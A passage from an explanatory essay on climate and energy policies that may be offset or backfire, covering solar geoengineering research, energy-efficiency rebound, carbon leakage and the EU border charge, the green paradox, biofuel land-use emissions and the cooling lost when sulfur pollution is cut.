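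*Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes former officials who say American and European policymakers are privately taking an interest in the subject. One of them, Craig Segall, said this interest was so far largely limited to the left.

So far, the keenest supporters of solar geoengineering have mostly been people who favour climate policy, the opposite of what one would expect if politicians were already using the technology as an excuse for inaction. But this could change quickly. Cynthia Scharf, a former United Nations official, told Hiar that conservative populists might rush to embrace solar geoengineering in a crisis, and Banks has shown what their argument could be.

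Interest in solar geoengineering rose while climate policy struggled, but that does not show that the research weakened emissions cuts. Joshua Elliott, whose programme organised the Reykjavik summit, told Heatmap that existing plans had already failed and that Trump's second election was a "nail in the coffin". On this account, weak emissions cuts led people to consider geoengineering, much as taking more risks probably led some people to seek PrEP. SRM360's *Facts and Myths* points out that the effect on emissions would be hard to determine even in retrospect, because there is no world without solar geoengineering to compare with.

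Evidence from earlier responses to climate change is also inconclusive. In the 1990s, people worried that talk of adapting to climate change would undermine emissions cuts, and they later had the same worry about removing carbon dioxide from the air. SRM360 reports that opponents of strict cuts did promote both as alternatives, but that it is difficult to tell whether cuts would otherwise have been faster.

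### The argument against research

The case for stopping research rests on four premises:

1. Research makes solar geoengineering look more feasible or more normal.
2. When it looks that way, individuals, voters, governments or companies do less to cut emissions.
3. Stopping the research would prevent this.
4. The harm from slower cuts is greater than any good the research makes possible.

The evidence on how research affects the technology's image is mixed. Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* describes the fear of "normalization", that assessing an option alongside others makes its use more likely even if the evidence doesn't justify it. But experiments made ocean iron fertilisation look worse, and the balanced text in Antoan and colleagues' survey lowered people's faith in a technological fix.

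Researchers have tested the premise about slower cuts fairly well for individuals and voters, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts, and large effects look unlikely. For governments and companies, the evidence is mainly historical parallels and recent statements like Banks's, which show a motive but not a change in emissions. In SRM360's informal *Emissions survey* of 29 experts in November 2025, some expected solar geoengineering to delay emissions cuts and others expected it to speed them up.

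It is harder to test whether stopping research would help. The idea is already widely known, and ending public funding would not by itself stop private companies and might leave them as the main source of information about their own products.

The comparison of harm and benefit decides the sign, and proof of deterrence would not settle it. Suppose, with invented figures, that research delays emissions cuts by enough to add 0.1°C to peak warming. Suppose also that it gives governments a chance *q* of later using the technology well, which would lower the peak by 0.5°C. Then:

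expected change in peak warming = 0.1 − 0.5*q*

Research raises expected warming if *q* is below 20% and lowers it if *q* is above 20%. Deterrence is certain in both cases. Measuring only temperature also leaves out ocean acidification, changes in rainfall and the danger of stopping geoengineering suddenly. But research could do good even if nobody used the technology, by persuading a panicking government not to try something dangerous.

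The example treats the delay and the later benefit as independent, but they may not be. In the model from *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*, solar geoengineering is beneficial only if the world also cuts emissions strongly, the risk of failure is extremely low and governments phase it out gradually. If that is right, research that weakens emissions cuts would both add to warming and make the technology less likely to be worth using.

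## Rebound: when energy efficiency raises energy use

Energy efficiency is far less controversial than solar geoengineering. A more efficient car, boiler or factory does the same job with less fuel. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reports that planners expect efficiency to provide up to 40% of the cuts in global greenhouse gas emissions over two decades. But efficiency also makes energy services cheaper, so people use more of them. The rebound effect is the share of the expected energy saving that is lost as a result. If it exceeds 100%, energy use rises. Some people fear, by similar logic, that making AI systems more dependable will lead companies to build and sell more of them.

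### Jevons and the modern claim

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons worried that Britain would run out of cheap coal. He rejected the suggestion that more economical engines would reduce consumption: "The very contrary is the truth." An engine that burned less coal was cheaper to run, so more mines, mills and railways would use one. *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part I* (Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway, 2025) traces the idea back to 1838, when a writer named Parkes argued that saving fuel would widen the range of work that steam engines could do.

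The oil crises of the 1970s revived the argument. Daniel Khazzoom warned that efficiency standards for cars and appliances might save much less than governments hoped, and Leonard Brookes made a similar case for whole economies. In 1992 the economist Harry Saunders gave the name "Khazzoom–Brookes postulate" to the claim that, if energy prices stay the same, efficiency improvements that pay for themselves raise energy use above what it would have been without them. Other researchers, including Amory Lovins and Michael Grubb, thought the rebound was likely to be small.

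The postulate is hard to test because it compares actual energy use with what it would have been without the efficiency gains. British coal use grew enormously as steam engines improved, but so did population, incomes and trade, and coal use might have grown a great deal even with worse engines.

### A more efficient car

Direct rebound is extra use of the thing that has become more efficient. Indirect rebound is the energy needed to provide whatever else people buy with the money they save. Economy-wide rebound includes both, along with changes in energy prices, production and economic growth. Researchers draw these boundaries differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

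Suppose, with invented figures, that a household drives 10,000 km a year in a car that burns 8 litres of petrol per 100 km, or 800 litres a year. It switches to a car that costs the same but burns 6 litres per 100 km. If it drove as before, it would save 200 litres a year. But with petrol at $1.50 a litre, fuel for each kilometre now costs 9 cents instead of 12, so the household drives 11,000 km. It burns 660 litres and saves only 140. The extra driving uses 60 of the 200 litres it would have saved, so the direct rebound is 30%.

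The household also has $210 left over. If producing the things it buys takes the energy equivalent of 0.1 litres per dollar, spending the money uses the equivalent of another 21 litres, an indirect rebound of about 10%. If the household instead buys a plane ticket and its share of the jet fuel is 140 litres, that cancels the saving.

Direct rebound alone would cause a backfire only if the household drove more than 13,333 km, a third more than before. As with risk compensation, the larger the improvement, the more people's habits have to change to cancel it.

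### Estimates for driving and household electricity

Economists can rarely assign efficient cars to drivers at random, so they mostly study how people respond to fuel prices. The fuel cost per kilometre is the price per litre divided by the number of kilometres driven per litre. If drivers care only about that cost, a small improvement in efficiency should affect their driving as much as a fall in the petrol price of the same percentage. So if a 10% fall in price leads to 2% more driving, the direct rebound is about 20%.

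Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, collected the studies they considered most reliable. For driving and household electricity in rich countries, these studies generally implied a direct rebound of 5 to 40%, with most estimates between 5 and 25%. Two estimates for electricity, from California and Connecticut, were 9% and 12%. A German estimate for driving was unusually high, at 46%. Estimates from poorer countries mostly fell between 10 and 40%, but the data were much worse.

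These figures assume that people respond to better fuel efficiency as they would to cheaper fuel, and the evidence on that conflicts. Some drivers may respond more to petrol prices because they see them whenever they fill up, in which case the method overstates rebound. Others may respond more to efficiency because it lasts longer than a price change. Most of the reliable studies also cover only a few years, so they might miss rebound from people eventually choosing to live further from work because driving is cheaper.

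Efficiency programmes often change other things besides efficiency. Mexico's government gave people cash and cheap loans to replace old appliances. Households that replaced a refrigerator used only 7% less electricity, and those that replaced an air conditioner used more than before. The air conditioner replacements therefore backfired, although better efficiency may not have caused all of the increase. The new appliances may have been larger or quieter, and the subsidy left people with more money to spend.

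A costly efficiency rule, such as one that makes cars more expensive, leaves buyers with less to spend on other things that take energy to produce. Gillingham and colleagues note that the rebound from such a policy could be negative, meaning that the policy saves more energy than engineers predicted.

### The dispute over the whole economy

Gillingham and colleagues put the total rebound among consumers, including what they do with the money saved, at about 20 to 40% in most cases. They then considered what happens when lower demand makes energy cheaper for everyone else. In a simple supply and demand model, for small changes,

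price rebound = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

where *d* is the percentage by which buyers increase their use when the price falls by 1%, and *s* is the percentage by which producers cut supply. For oil, if *d* is 0.4 and *s* is 1, the price rebound is 29%. If *d* is 0.6 and *s* is 0.2, it is 75%. The price rebound can't reach 100% on its own, because the price stays lower only if people are still buying less oil than before.

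A backfire would therefore need another cause, and the usual candidate is economic growth. Efficient machines may help energy-intensive industries expand, or lead to inventions elsewhere that use more energy. Gillingham and colleagues found little good evidence on the size of this effect, but expected it to be small because people usually use energy alongside labour and machines and can't easily substitute it for them. Their best guess for the total rebound was 60% or less in most cases, with 30% from consumers, 25% from prices and 5% from growth.

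Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of economy-wide rebound and concluded that it may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. Twenty-one of the studies used general-equilibrium models, which represent an economy as equations in which prices adjust until supply matches demand. Researchers run the model with and without, say, a 5% improvement in efficiency and compare energy use. The average rebound in these studies was 58%. The other 12 studies used a range of methods and averaged 71%.

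A rebound of 55 or 60% is compatible with both reviews, although Gillingham and colleagues emphasise that efficiency still saves energy and Brockway and colleagues focus on how much of the saving is lost.

The estimates behind the averages also differ widely. One general-equilibrium study found a rebound of about 30% for the United Kingdom, while another found more than 100% for Scotland, largely because Scotland exports a lot of electricity to the rest of Britain. Results also depend on how easily firms can use energy in place of labour and machines, and modellers often have to assume this without good evidence. The 21 models share many of these assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 21 independent measurements would be.

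Even the same researchers can get very different answers with different methods. In an earlier paper, Brockway and others estimated the rebound in China at 208% with one method, which is a backfire, and 77% with another, which is a saving. For the United States, the same two methods gave 13% and 40%. The second method counts only growth in output as a cause of rebound. It also measures efficiency by energy use per dollar of output, which already reflects people's responses to efficiency as well as other changes, such as a shift from steelmaking to banking. The first method relies on a single equation for the whole economy, and its estimate for China was very imprecise, with a range that started at 55% and had no upper limit.

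### Does the saving disappear within four years?

In *Estimating the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect Using Empirically Identified Structural Vector Autoregressions*, Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2019) tried to avoid such assumptions by using historical US data on energy use, GDP and energy prices. They predicted each variable from recent values of all three, then separated the prediction errors into statistically independent shocks. They interpreted one kind of shock, a fall in energy use not caused by changes in GDP or prices, as an improvement in efficiency. The initial fall is the expected saving, and the rebound is the share of it that later disappears.

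In their main analysis of monthly data from 1992 to 2016, Bruns and colleagues estimated a rebound of 78% after one year, 94% after two and 101% after four (90% confidence interval 91 to 110%). Quarterly data going back to 1973 gave 116% after four years, with a wider interval of 81 to 138%. They concluded that cost-saving innovations in efficiency are unlikely to reduce energy use much in the long run.

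The method can't detect rebound that happens immediately. If a manufacturer puts a more efficient engine in a heavier car, the data show only the net change in fuel use. In an example from Bruns and colleagues, the method measures only three quarters of the true efficiency improvement, so a true rebound of 50% appears as 33%.

A more serious problem is that the shocks may not be improvements in efficiency. A mild winter also reduces energy use with little change in GDP. When normal weather returns, energy use recovers, and the recovery would appear in the model as rebound. Bruns and colleagues got similar results after adding industrial production and the mix of fuels, but neither would capture the weather. Their evidence that falls in energy use tend to be temporary is therefore stronger than their evidence that rebound is the reason.

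In a December 2025 study, Santetti used a related method that lets the economy's responses change over time. The rebound estimates were mostly just below 100%. Backfire was clearest in the early 1990s, when energy was getting cheaper and the US economy was growing quickly. This suggests that backfire depends on economic conditions, but Santetti also inferred efficiency from unexplained falls in energy use, so the same doubt applies.

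Other recent work starts from particular products. Heun, Semieniuk and Brockway (2025), in *Energetic and Economic Aspects of Rebound, Part II*, calculated a rebound of 56% for a more efficient car and 67% for a more efficient lamp, including an allowance for economic growth. Heun (2025), in a note about the paper, also titled *Part II*, adds that the lamp's rebound can reach 128% once lower energy prices are included. This is hard to reconcile with the supply and demand model above, in which a lower price can offset only part of the remaining saving.

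Researchers are also trying to make estimates from different countries comparable. Bordón-Lesme, Chen and Freire González (2025), in *Worldwide Rebound Effects*, estimated direct and indirect rebound for 43 countries using one framework. *Energy efficiency and energy rebound across heterogeneous technologies* (2026), which covers 85 countries, found that estimates depend on whether one assumes that all the countries have access to the same technology.

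This evidence does not settle whether greater efficiency raises energy use across a whole economy. Blackburn (2020) wrote that a formal test of Jevons's claim "remains elusive", and this still seems right, since nobody can observe the same economy with and without an improvement. A rebound of around 50% looks plausible, and one near 100% is possible. The sign uncertainty is more serious here than for seatbelts or PrEP because it concerns the outcome the policy is meant to improve. But even an energy saving that lasts only a few years reduces the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

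The more immediate danger is that governments will overestimate how much energy efficiency improvements will save. Brockway and colleagues found that the models behind major climate scenarios leave out many causes of rebound. In 2012 the International Energy Agency assumed an economy-wide rebound of only 10%. If the true figure is 50% or more, countries will need much more clean energy than such scenarios imply.

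### More energy use can still leave people better off

Energy use is an imperfect measure of harm to the climate. Brockway and colleagues describe a model of a Nordic country in which more efficient homes reduced energy use, with a rebound of about 40%, but increased carbon emissions. Emissions rose because the saved electricity was already low in carbon, while some of the extra activity elsewhere was not. Conversely, if the extra energy people use is electricity from wind farms, efficiency can raise total energy use while barely changing emissions.

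Rebound also gives people things they want, such as warmer homes and more travel. Suppose the household with the new car drives 14,000 km instead of 11,000. It now burns 840 litres, 40 more than with the old car, so the rebound is 120%. But it saves 3 cents on each of the 10,000 km it would have driven anyway, or $300 in all. The other 4,000 km were not worth 12 cents each to the household but are worth at least 9. If their average value is halfway between, at 10.5 cents, they add $60 of benefit, for a total of $360. If each litre of petrol does 50 cents of climate damage, the extra 40 litres do $20 of harm. Even if each extra kilometre also causes 5 cents of congestion and accidents, or $200 in all, the total harm is $220, which is less than the benefit.

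Gillingham and colleagues conclude that rebound is a benefit unless its costs to other people are severe. But the extra driving, considered separately from the better car, can do net harm even when those costs aren't very large. In the original example, on the same assumptions, driving an extra 1,000 km was worth $15 more to the household than it paid for the fuel, but burning another 60 litres did $30 of climate damage. If petrol is untaxed, the best result would be the efficient car without the extra trips.

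### Carbon prices and caps

A carbon tax can discourage those trips. If it raises the price of petrol by 50 cents to $2 a litre, each kilometre in the efficient car costs 12 cents, the same as in the old one. The household then has no reason to drive more than it used to, unless the government's spending of the revenue makes it richer. A driver who still makes an extra trip pays for the climate damage, so the trips people still make are more likely to be worth their full cost.

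Santetti describes a model of Austrian households in which a 43% tax on fossil fuels cancelled an economy-wide rebound of 65%. The International Energy Agency similarly raised fuel duty in a scenario so that lower demand for oil did not make petrol and diesel cheaper for drivers. Brockway and Sorrell (2021) list carbon taxes and more ambitious efficiency targets, which account for losing some of the saving, as possible responses to rebound.

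A cap limits emissions directly. If a government issues permits for 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and enforces the limit, rebound raises the price of permits rather than the amount emitted. A household that saves fuel leaves permits for someone else to use, so efficiency makes the cap cheaper to meet but does not reduce emissions further unless the government also tightens the cap. A cap does not limit emissions outside the area it covers, and it can cause them to rise.

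## Displacement: carbon leakage, the green paradox and biofuel land use

A climate policy can cause emissions beyond its reach that shrink or reverse its benefit. These emissions may occur in another country (carbon leakage), in an earlier year (the green paradox), or on land that farmers clear to replace crops turned into fuel (indirect land-use change). All three are harder to observe than rebound because they usually happen far from the people the policy covers.

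### Carbon leakage

Carbon leakage happens when a climate policy raises emissions outside the area it covers. This happens in two ways. Companies that have to pay for their emissions may move production abroad or lose customers to foreign rivals. And if a large economy burns less fossil fuel, the world price falls and other countries buy more.

leakage rate = rise in emissions elsewhere ÷ fall in emissions inside the area

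The leakage rate equals the offset share if policymakers expected the domestic cut to be the whole effect. The rate depends heavily on whether companies reduce emissions by cleaning up production or by producing less. In an invented example, a carbon price cuts emissions from a country's steel mills by 100 tonnes, of which 80 come from cleaner furnaces and 20 from lost sales. Foreign mills replace the lost output but emit a third more per tonne of steel, which adds about 27 tonnes of emissions and makes the leakage rate 27%. If all 100 tonnes had come from lost sales, the rate would be 133% and the policy would backfire.

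The fuel price channel depends on producers. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, considers what happens if oil, gas and coal owners sell the same amount whatever the price. Every barrel that one country gives up is then burned in another, and leakage is 100%. He compares the countries that cut emissions to churchgoers who put money in the collection tray, only for the people behind them to take it out. If producers do respond to price, the supply and demand model used for rebound gives

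leakage through fuel prices = *hd* ÷ (*hd* + *s*)

where *h* is the share of the fuel used outside the policy's area, *d* is now the price response of those users alone, and *s* is the response of producers, as before. If *h* is 85%, *d* is 0.4 and *s* is 1, leakage is 25%. If *s* is only 0.2, it is 63%. Like the price rebound, this channel can't cause a backfire on its own.

Models of the world economy usually include both channels. In 2012 Christoph Böhringer, Edward Balistreri and Thomas Rutherford compared a dozen of them and found leakage rates of 5 to 19%, averaging 12%. A 2005 model by Mustafa Babiker reached 130% by assuming that heavy industry has large economies of scale and can relocate. So climate policy could in theory raise global emissions, but only with much more relocation than most modellers expect.

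The EU emissions trading system is the best place to look for relocation. Since 2005 it has capped the emissions of more than 12,000 power stations and factories and let their owners trade permits. *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compares French manufacturers in the system with similar firms outside it. The regulated firms cut emissions by 14% relative to the others in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012.

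If these firms had lost business to foreign rivals, their output and employment should have fallen too, but neither fell detectably. If they had started buying their most carbon-intensive parts from abroad, their imports should have risen. The estimated rise was 4.5%, which could easily be chance. Even a rise of 18.6%, the highest that Colmer and colleagues considered consistent with their data, would explain at most a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added. The regulated firms seem to have invested more in equipment, which suggests that they cut emissions mostly by making their own production cleaner.

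The size of the cut is less certain than the absence of relocation. When Colmer and colleagues required very close matches between firms, they lost almost half the sample and the estimates were no longer statistically significant. Earlier studies found no reduction in emissions among German or Lithuanian manufacturers. Their French study also can't detect leakage through fuel prices, because cheaper oil is available to regulated and unregulated firms alike. Its conclusion that the system cut global emissions is still plausible, since leakage through fuel prices alone would not cancel the whole saving.

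Manufacturers also had little reason to leave in those years. They received most of their permits free, and the permit price rarely exceeded €30 and fell almost to zero in 2007. The evidence is therefore reassuring about a modest carbon price with generous exemptions, but less informative about a high price without them.

### Europe's border charge

The EU is now replacing the free permits with a charge on imports, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to S&P Global, covers aluminium, cement, electricity, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. Companies that import at least 50 tonnes of these goods a year must declare the emissions from making them and hand over a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP), a forum of governments with carbon markets, gives 30 September 2027 as the first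 deadline, for goods imported in 2026.

The certificate price follows the price of EU permits. It was €75.36 a tonne for the first quarter of 2026, according to S&P Global's *Brussels confirms first CBAM certificate price for Q1 2026 at Eur75.36/mtCO2e* (2026). At that price, an importer would pay about €151,000 in certificates for 1,000 tonnes of steel that caused 2,000 tonnes of emissions. Importers will pay far less at first, because they get a deduction that matches the free permits European producers still receive. They also get a deduction for any carbon price already paid where the goods were made. The EU is reducing the free permits by 2.5% a year in 2026 and 2027, then faster, until none are left in 2034.

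Once the charge applies in full, a steelmaker will gain little by moving abroad to sell to Europeans. But foreign companies may sell the output of their cleanest plants to Europe and the rest elsewhere, which would change trade without changing emissions. The charge also does nothing about leakage through fuel prices. This may be why border charges reduced average leakage only from 12% to 8% in the models that Böhringer and his co-authors compared.

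### The green paradox

Fossil fuel owners also respond to the demand they expect in future. Sinn argued that this could make climate policy counterproductive, a possibility he called the green paradox. His argument runs as follows:

1. The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave the barrel in the ground and sell it later.
2. Waiting is worthwhile only if the profit on the barrel will grow at least as fast as the invested money.
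3. A government announces a carbon tax that will become steadily stricter. This reduces the expected profit on later sales more than on current ones.
4. Owners therefore sell more now. The price falls and people burn more fuel.
5. If owners will sell all their fuel sooner or later, total emissions stay the same and the warming arrives earlier.

Suppose an oil owner can make a $50 profit on a barrel today and earn 5% a year by investing it. In ten years the $50 will have become $81. If the owner expects a profit of $85 from selling the barrel in ten years, waiting is better, but if a new tax will take $10 of that, selling now is better.

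What matters in this argument is how the tax changes over time. A tax that always takes the same share of profits makes owners poorer but gives them no reason to sell sooner or later. For a tax on the sale price, Sinn calculated how fast the rate can rise before it speeds up extraction:

fastest harmless growth in the tax rate = owner's discount rate × (extraction cost ÷ price)

In 2006 a barrel of oil cost about $10 to produce and sold for about $65. With a discount rate of 5%, the limit on the tax's growth is roughly 0.8% a year. A tax that rose from 20% to 21% in a year would grow by 5%, far above that limit. Many governments plan to start with a low carbon price and raise it gradually, the pattern Sinn warned about.

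### When would total damage rise?

Burning some fuel earlier is not necessarily worse overall. Gerlagh (2010), in *Too Much Oil*, therefore distinguishes a weak green paradox, in which emissions rise now, from a strong one, in which total climate damage over all years, with later damage discounted, also rises.

Suppose a tonne of carbon does $10 of damage if people burn it early and $8, after discounting, if they burn it late. A policy brings forward 10 tonnes and persuades owners to leave *L* tonnes in the ground that they would otherwise have sold late. Then:

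change in damage = 10 × (10 − 8) − 8*L* = 20 − 8*L*

If *L* is zero, damage rises by $20 and the paradox is strong. If *L* is more than 2.5 tonnes, damage falls, even though emissions rise at first. In this example, the policy does good overall if it keeps more than one tonne in the ground for every four it brings forward.

The strong form therefore occurs only if owners eventually extract nearly all their fuel, whatever the policy. Gerlagh shows how much the result depends on this, using a series of models in which clean energy becomes cheaper. Both forms of the paradox occur when the stock of fuel is fixed, every unit costs the same to extract, and clean energy is a perfect substitute. If extraction gets more expensive as the easy deposits run out, cheaper clean energy makes the last deposits not worth extracting, which counteracts the strong form. If clean energy is an imperfect substitute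 that gets more expensive as people use more of it, even the weak form can disappear.

*Global Warming and the Green Paradox* (van der Ploeg and Withagen, 2015) concludes that neither form of the green paradox arises if governments tax carbon from the start at a rate equal to the damage it does. The danger comes from taxes that governments postpone or raise too steeply, and from clean-energy subsidies used in place of a tax.

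Sinn expected owners to extract everything because hydrogen and electricity are poor substitutes for some uses of oil. He found it hard to imagine helicopters and fighter planes running on hydrogen, so somebody would always pay enough for the last barrels. This argument is more convincing for oil than for coal, because coal is so plentiful that its owners earn little from its scarcity, and power stations have good alternatives to it. Gerlagh reports that coal reserves contain 500 to 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, while staying below 2°C of warming meant emitting well under 500 billion tonnes from all sources after 2010. Much of the benefit of climate policy would therefore come from leaving coal in the ground.

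### Testing the green paradox

Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) ran what they believed was the first empirical test of the green paradox in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*. In November 1990 the United States passed a law to cap sulfur dioxide emissions from coal-fired power stations. The cap took effect in 1995. If Sinn's reasoning applied, mine owners should have sold more coal in the four years between, especially coal high in sulfur.

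Coal prices on the open market were 9% lower in 1990–1992 than in the three years before. But the power stations facing the new cap did not burn more coal overall than comparable ones, and they switched to cleaner coal. Most bought their coal on long contracts, so they could not benefit from the lower price. Those that bought more than 40% of their coal on the open market did burn more. Most of the price fall had happened by 1990, when the law was in force for only six weeks, which weakens the evidence that the law caused it. The market may have anticipated the law, which the president had proposed in 1989, or coal may have become cheaper for other reasons.

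The Waxman-Markey bill, which the House of Representatives passed in 2009, would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and reduced them by 83% by 2050. The Senate's effort to pass a similar law collapsed in April 2010. *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017) found that the price of coal for future delivery rose when the Senate effort collapsed, and estimated that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by then. However, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill began the same week, so it is difficult to say why energy prices moved.

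*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) compares daily changes in the estimated probability of a US cap-and-trade law with changes in the price of oil for delivery over the next two years. The probability estimates come from the prices of online bets, placed from May 2009 to December 2010, on whether the law would be adopted by the end of 2010. They peaked at 57%. A rise in the probability from 0 to 100% would have lowered oil prices by 3.4%. If a 1% fall in price raises oil use by 0.6%, passing the bill would have increased world oil consumption by about 2% before the cap took effect.

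A recession could also have lowered oil prices, but it should have lowered copper and aluminium prices too, and those did not change with the bill's chances of passing. American oil inventories fell as the bill's chances rose, as one would expect if people were using more oil. The betting market was small, though, with only about a dozen contracts traded on a typical day.

This is good evidence for the mechanism behind the weak form, but it does not establish the strong form. Burning two percent of the world's oil emits roughly a quarter of a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, whereas the bill was meant to cut US emissions by more than five billion tonnes a year by 2050. The early increase could outweigh that cut only if people elsewhere, or later, burned nearly all the fuel that Americans gave up.

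But the bill failed, so there were no later savings. Norman and Schlenker estimate that the debate alone caused people to burn an extra 8 to 10 million tonnes of oil, about as much as the world uses in a day, so in that sense the attempt to pass the bill backfired slightly.

Expecting demand to fall can instead reduce oil production, because new fields take years and large sums to develop and companies may decide not to invest. *The Impact of Climate Policy on Oil and Gas Investment* (Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti, 2023) found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5% between 2015 and 2019. *The End of Oil* (Kellogg, 2024) models the world oil market with both the rush to sell and the reluctance to invest. With the inputs Kellogg considers best supported, the reluctance to invest has the larger effect, and an expected decline in demand lowers total oil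 production by 4.8% compared with an unexpected one. The rush to sell would have a much larger effect than the reluctance to invest only if investments paid off quickly and producers were nearly as patient as buyers of US Treasury bills.

These findings may be compatible. Owners can sell stored oil at once, but cancelling a field reduces supply only years later. Announcing a climate policy could therefore raise emissions for a while but lower them in total.

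### Biofuels and cleared land

Burning corn ethanol releases carbon dioxide that the plants took from the air as they grew. Early assessments therefore counted mainly the emissions from farming and distilling, and corn ethanol looked about 20% better for the climate than petrol. But when a government requires fuel companies to buy ethanol, they compete for corn already grown for food and animal feed, and its price rises. People and livestock may then eat less, and farmers may raise yields on their existing fields or plough up forest and grassland, which releases the carbon stored in plants and soil. Clearing land in one place because cropland elsewhere is now used for fuel is called indirect land-use change.

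Timothy Searchinger and colleagues made the problem famous in a 2008 paper in *Science*, which modelled an increase of 56 billion litres a year in US corn ethanol. In their model, the ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares, and farmers around the world cleared 10.8 million hectares to make up for it. Before counting land clearing, petrol emitted the equivalent of 92 grams of carbon dioxide per megajoule of fuel and ethanol emitted 74. Clearing added another 104 grams to ethanol's figure when spread over 30 years, making its total emissions nearly twice those of petrol.

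On these figures, ethanol saves 18 grams a year for each megajoule of annual production, while the clearing releases about 3,100 grams at the start, which would take around 170 years to offset. Michael Wang and Zia Haq, who worked on fuel emissions for the US Department of Energy, objected that Searchinger's scenario involved twice as much corn ethanol as the law required and underestimated how much crop yields would improve.

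Most later estimates were lower. In 2010 Thomas Hertel and colleagues calculated 27 grams for land-use change, largely because they gave more weight to higher yields, lower food consumption and the leftover grain that distilleries sell as animal feed. That was still enough to cancel ethanol's advantage. California's regulator adopted 19.8 grams in 2015. In 2021 Melissa Scully and colleagues estimated about 4 grams for land-use change and 51 for ethanol's total emissions, 46% below petrol.

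In a 2022 *PNAS* study, Tyler Lark and colleagues estimated that the US fuel mandate raised corn prices by 30% and other crop prices by 20%. They also estimated that it expanded the area planted with corn by 8.7% and total cropland by 2.4% between 2008 and 2016. They attributed emissions of about 39 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule to land-use change within the United States alone, and concluded that corn ethanol's emissions were no lower than petrol's and probably at least 24% higher.

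Farzad Taheripour, an agricultural economist at Purdue University, and several co-authors disputed this, arguing that much of the "new" cropland was old farmland that had been resting for a few years and held less carbon than Lark's team assumed, and that the study counted some fertiliser emissions twice. Lark and colleagues rejected this. Even if their 39 grams is right, the comparison with petrol depends on the estimate used for the other emissions. Adding 39 to the 47 grams that Scully's team found for farming, distilling and everything else gives 86, slightly less than petrol, not counting any land cleared abroad.

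The estimates fall above and below petrol's emissions because nobody can observe how much clearing biofuels cause indirectly. A Brazilian farmer who clears a field does not know whether American ethanol, Chinese demand for pork or a new road made it profitable. Researchers have to model what would have happened without the mandate, and small changes in the assumed yields or the type of land cleared can change the answer, as can the period over which they spread the initial release. Hertel's 27 grams a year comes from dividing a release of 800 grams by 30 years, and would be 8 grams if the release were spread over 100 years.

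Some of the low estimates of biofuel emissions also depend on people eating less. If higher prices lead poor families to buy less food, farmers clear less land and the fuel's estimated emissions fall. Anyone who objects to saving emissions in this way should judge the policy more harshly than they would from its carbon figure alone.

Palm oil is a clearer case than corn, because farmers in Indonesia and Malaysia have often drained peat swamps to grow it, and drained peat releases carbon for decades. A 2015 study for the European Commission by Hugo Valin and colleagues estimated that land-use change for palm oil diesel emits 231 grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule, more than twice the EU's figure of 94 for the fossil fuel it replaces. The study did not find high land-use emissions for every biofuel, since its estimate for corn ethanol was 14 grams.

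### How the rules count cleared land

EU law addresses indirect land-use change by limiting how much fuel from food and feed crops countries can count towards their renewable energy targets, and by phasing out by 2030 the fuels most likely to cause clearing. The Commission's 2019 criteria put palm oil in that category but not soybean oil. A biofuel's official emissions do not include those from indirect land-use change.

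The United States fuel mandate requires the Environmental Protection Agency to count significant indirect emissions. In 2010 the agency estimated that ethanol from a new, efficient, gas-fired plant would produce 21% lower emissions than petrol, just above the 20% reduction the law required. Plants that already existed in 2007 were exempt from that standard.

The calculation of the clean fuel production credit, a tax break for low-emission fuels, also used to include emissions from indirect land-use change. The tax law that President Trump signed in July 2025 excluded those emissions for fuel produced from 2026 and extended the credit to the end of 2029. Producers who meet certain wage rules can earn up to $1 a gallon, and the credit falls to zero as emissions approach 50 kilograms per million British thermal units. A fuel with emissions of 40 kilograms, including 10 from indirect land-use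 change, would have earned 20 cents a gallon under the old rule and would earn 40 cents under the new one, even though its effect on the climate is the same.

### Which kind of displacement has backfired?

The case for a backfire is strongest for biofuels. Palm oil diesel probably increased emissions by a wide margin. Corn ethanol may have done so too, though the sign of its effect is still disputed.

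The Waxman-Markey debate seems to have raised emissions slightly, which is consistent with the green paradox. But no study has shown that a climate policy increased total damage, and research on investment suggests that announcing a policy may reduce it.

The case that displacement reverses a policy's sign is weakest for carbon leakage, even though politicians worry about it most. Colmer and colleagues found almost no leakage through relocation, and in most models total leakage is well below 100%, the level at which it would cancel the policy's emissions cuts. Over the next few years, higher permit prices and the loss of free permits will test more severely whether leakage stays low.

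## Cleaner air and a warmer climate: the loss of sulfur's cooling effect

Carbon leakage and land clearing depend on how people respond to a policy, but cleaning the air can warm the planet without any such response, because the sulfur pollution that damages people's lungs also reflects sunlight. A government that cuts this pollution to save lives also allows warming that the pollution had been preventing. The offset share is little help here, since the policy still does what its designers wanted. Judging the policy requires weighing the gain in health against the extra warming.

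### How sulfur pollution cools the planet

Coal and heavy oil contain sulfur, which becomes sulfur dioxide when they burn. In the air, this gas turns into tiny sulfate particles, which reflect some sunlight directly and give water vapour something to condense on. A cloud that forms on more particles has more and smaller droplets, which reflect more light than the same amount of water in larger drops. Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues (2018), in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs*, calculated that this effect on clouds would account for about 94% of the cooling lost when ships switched to cleaner fuel.

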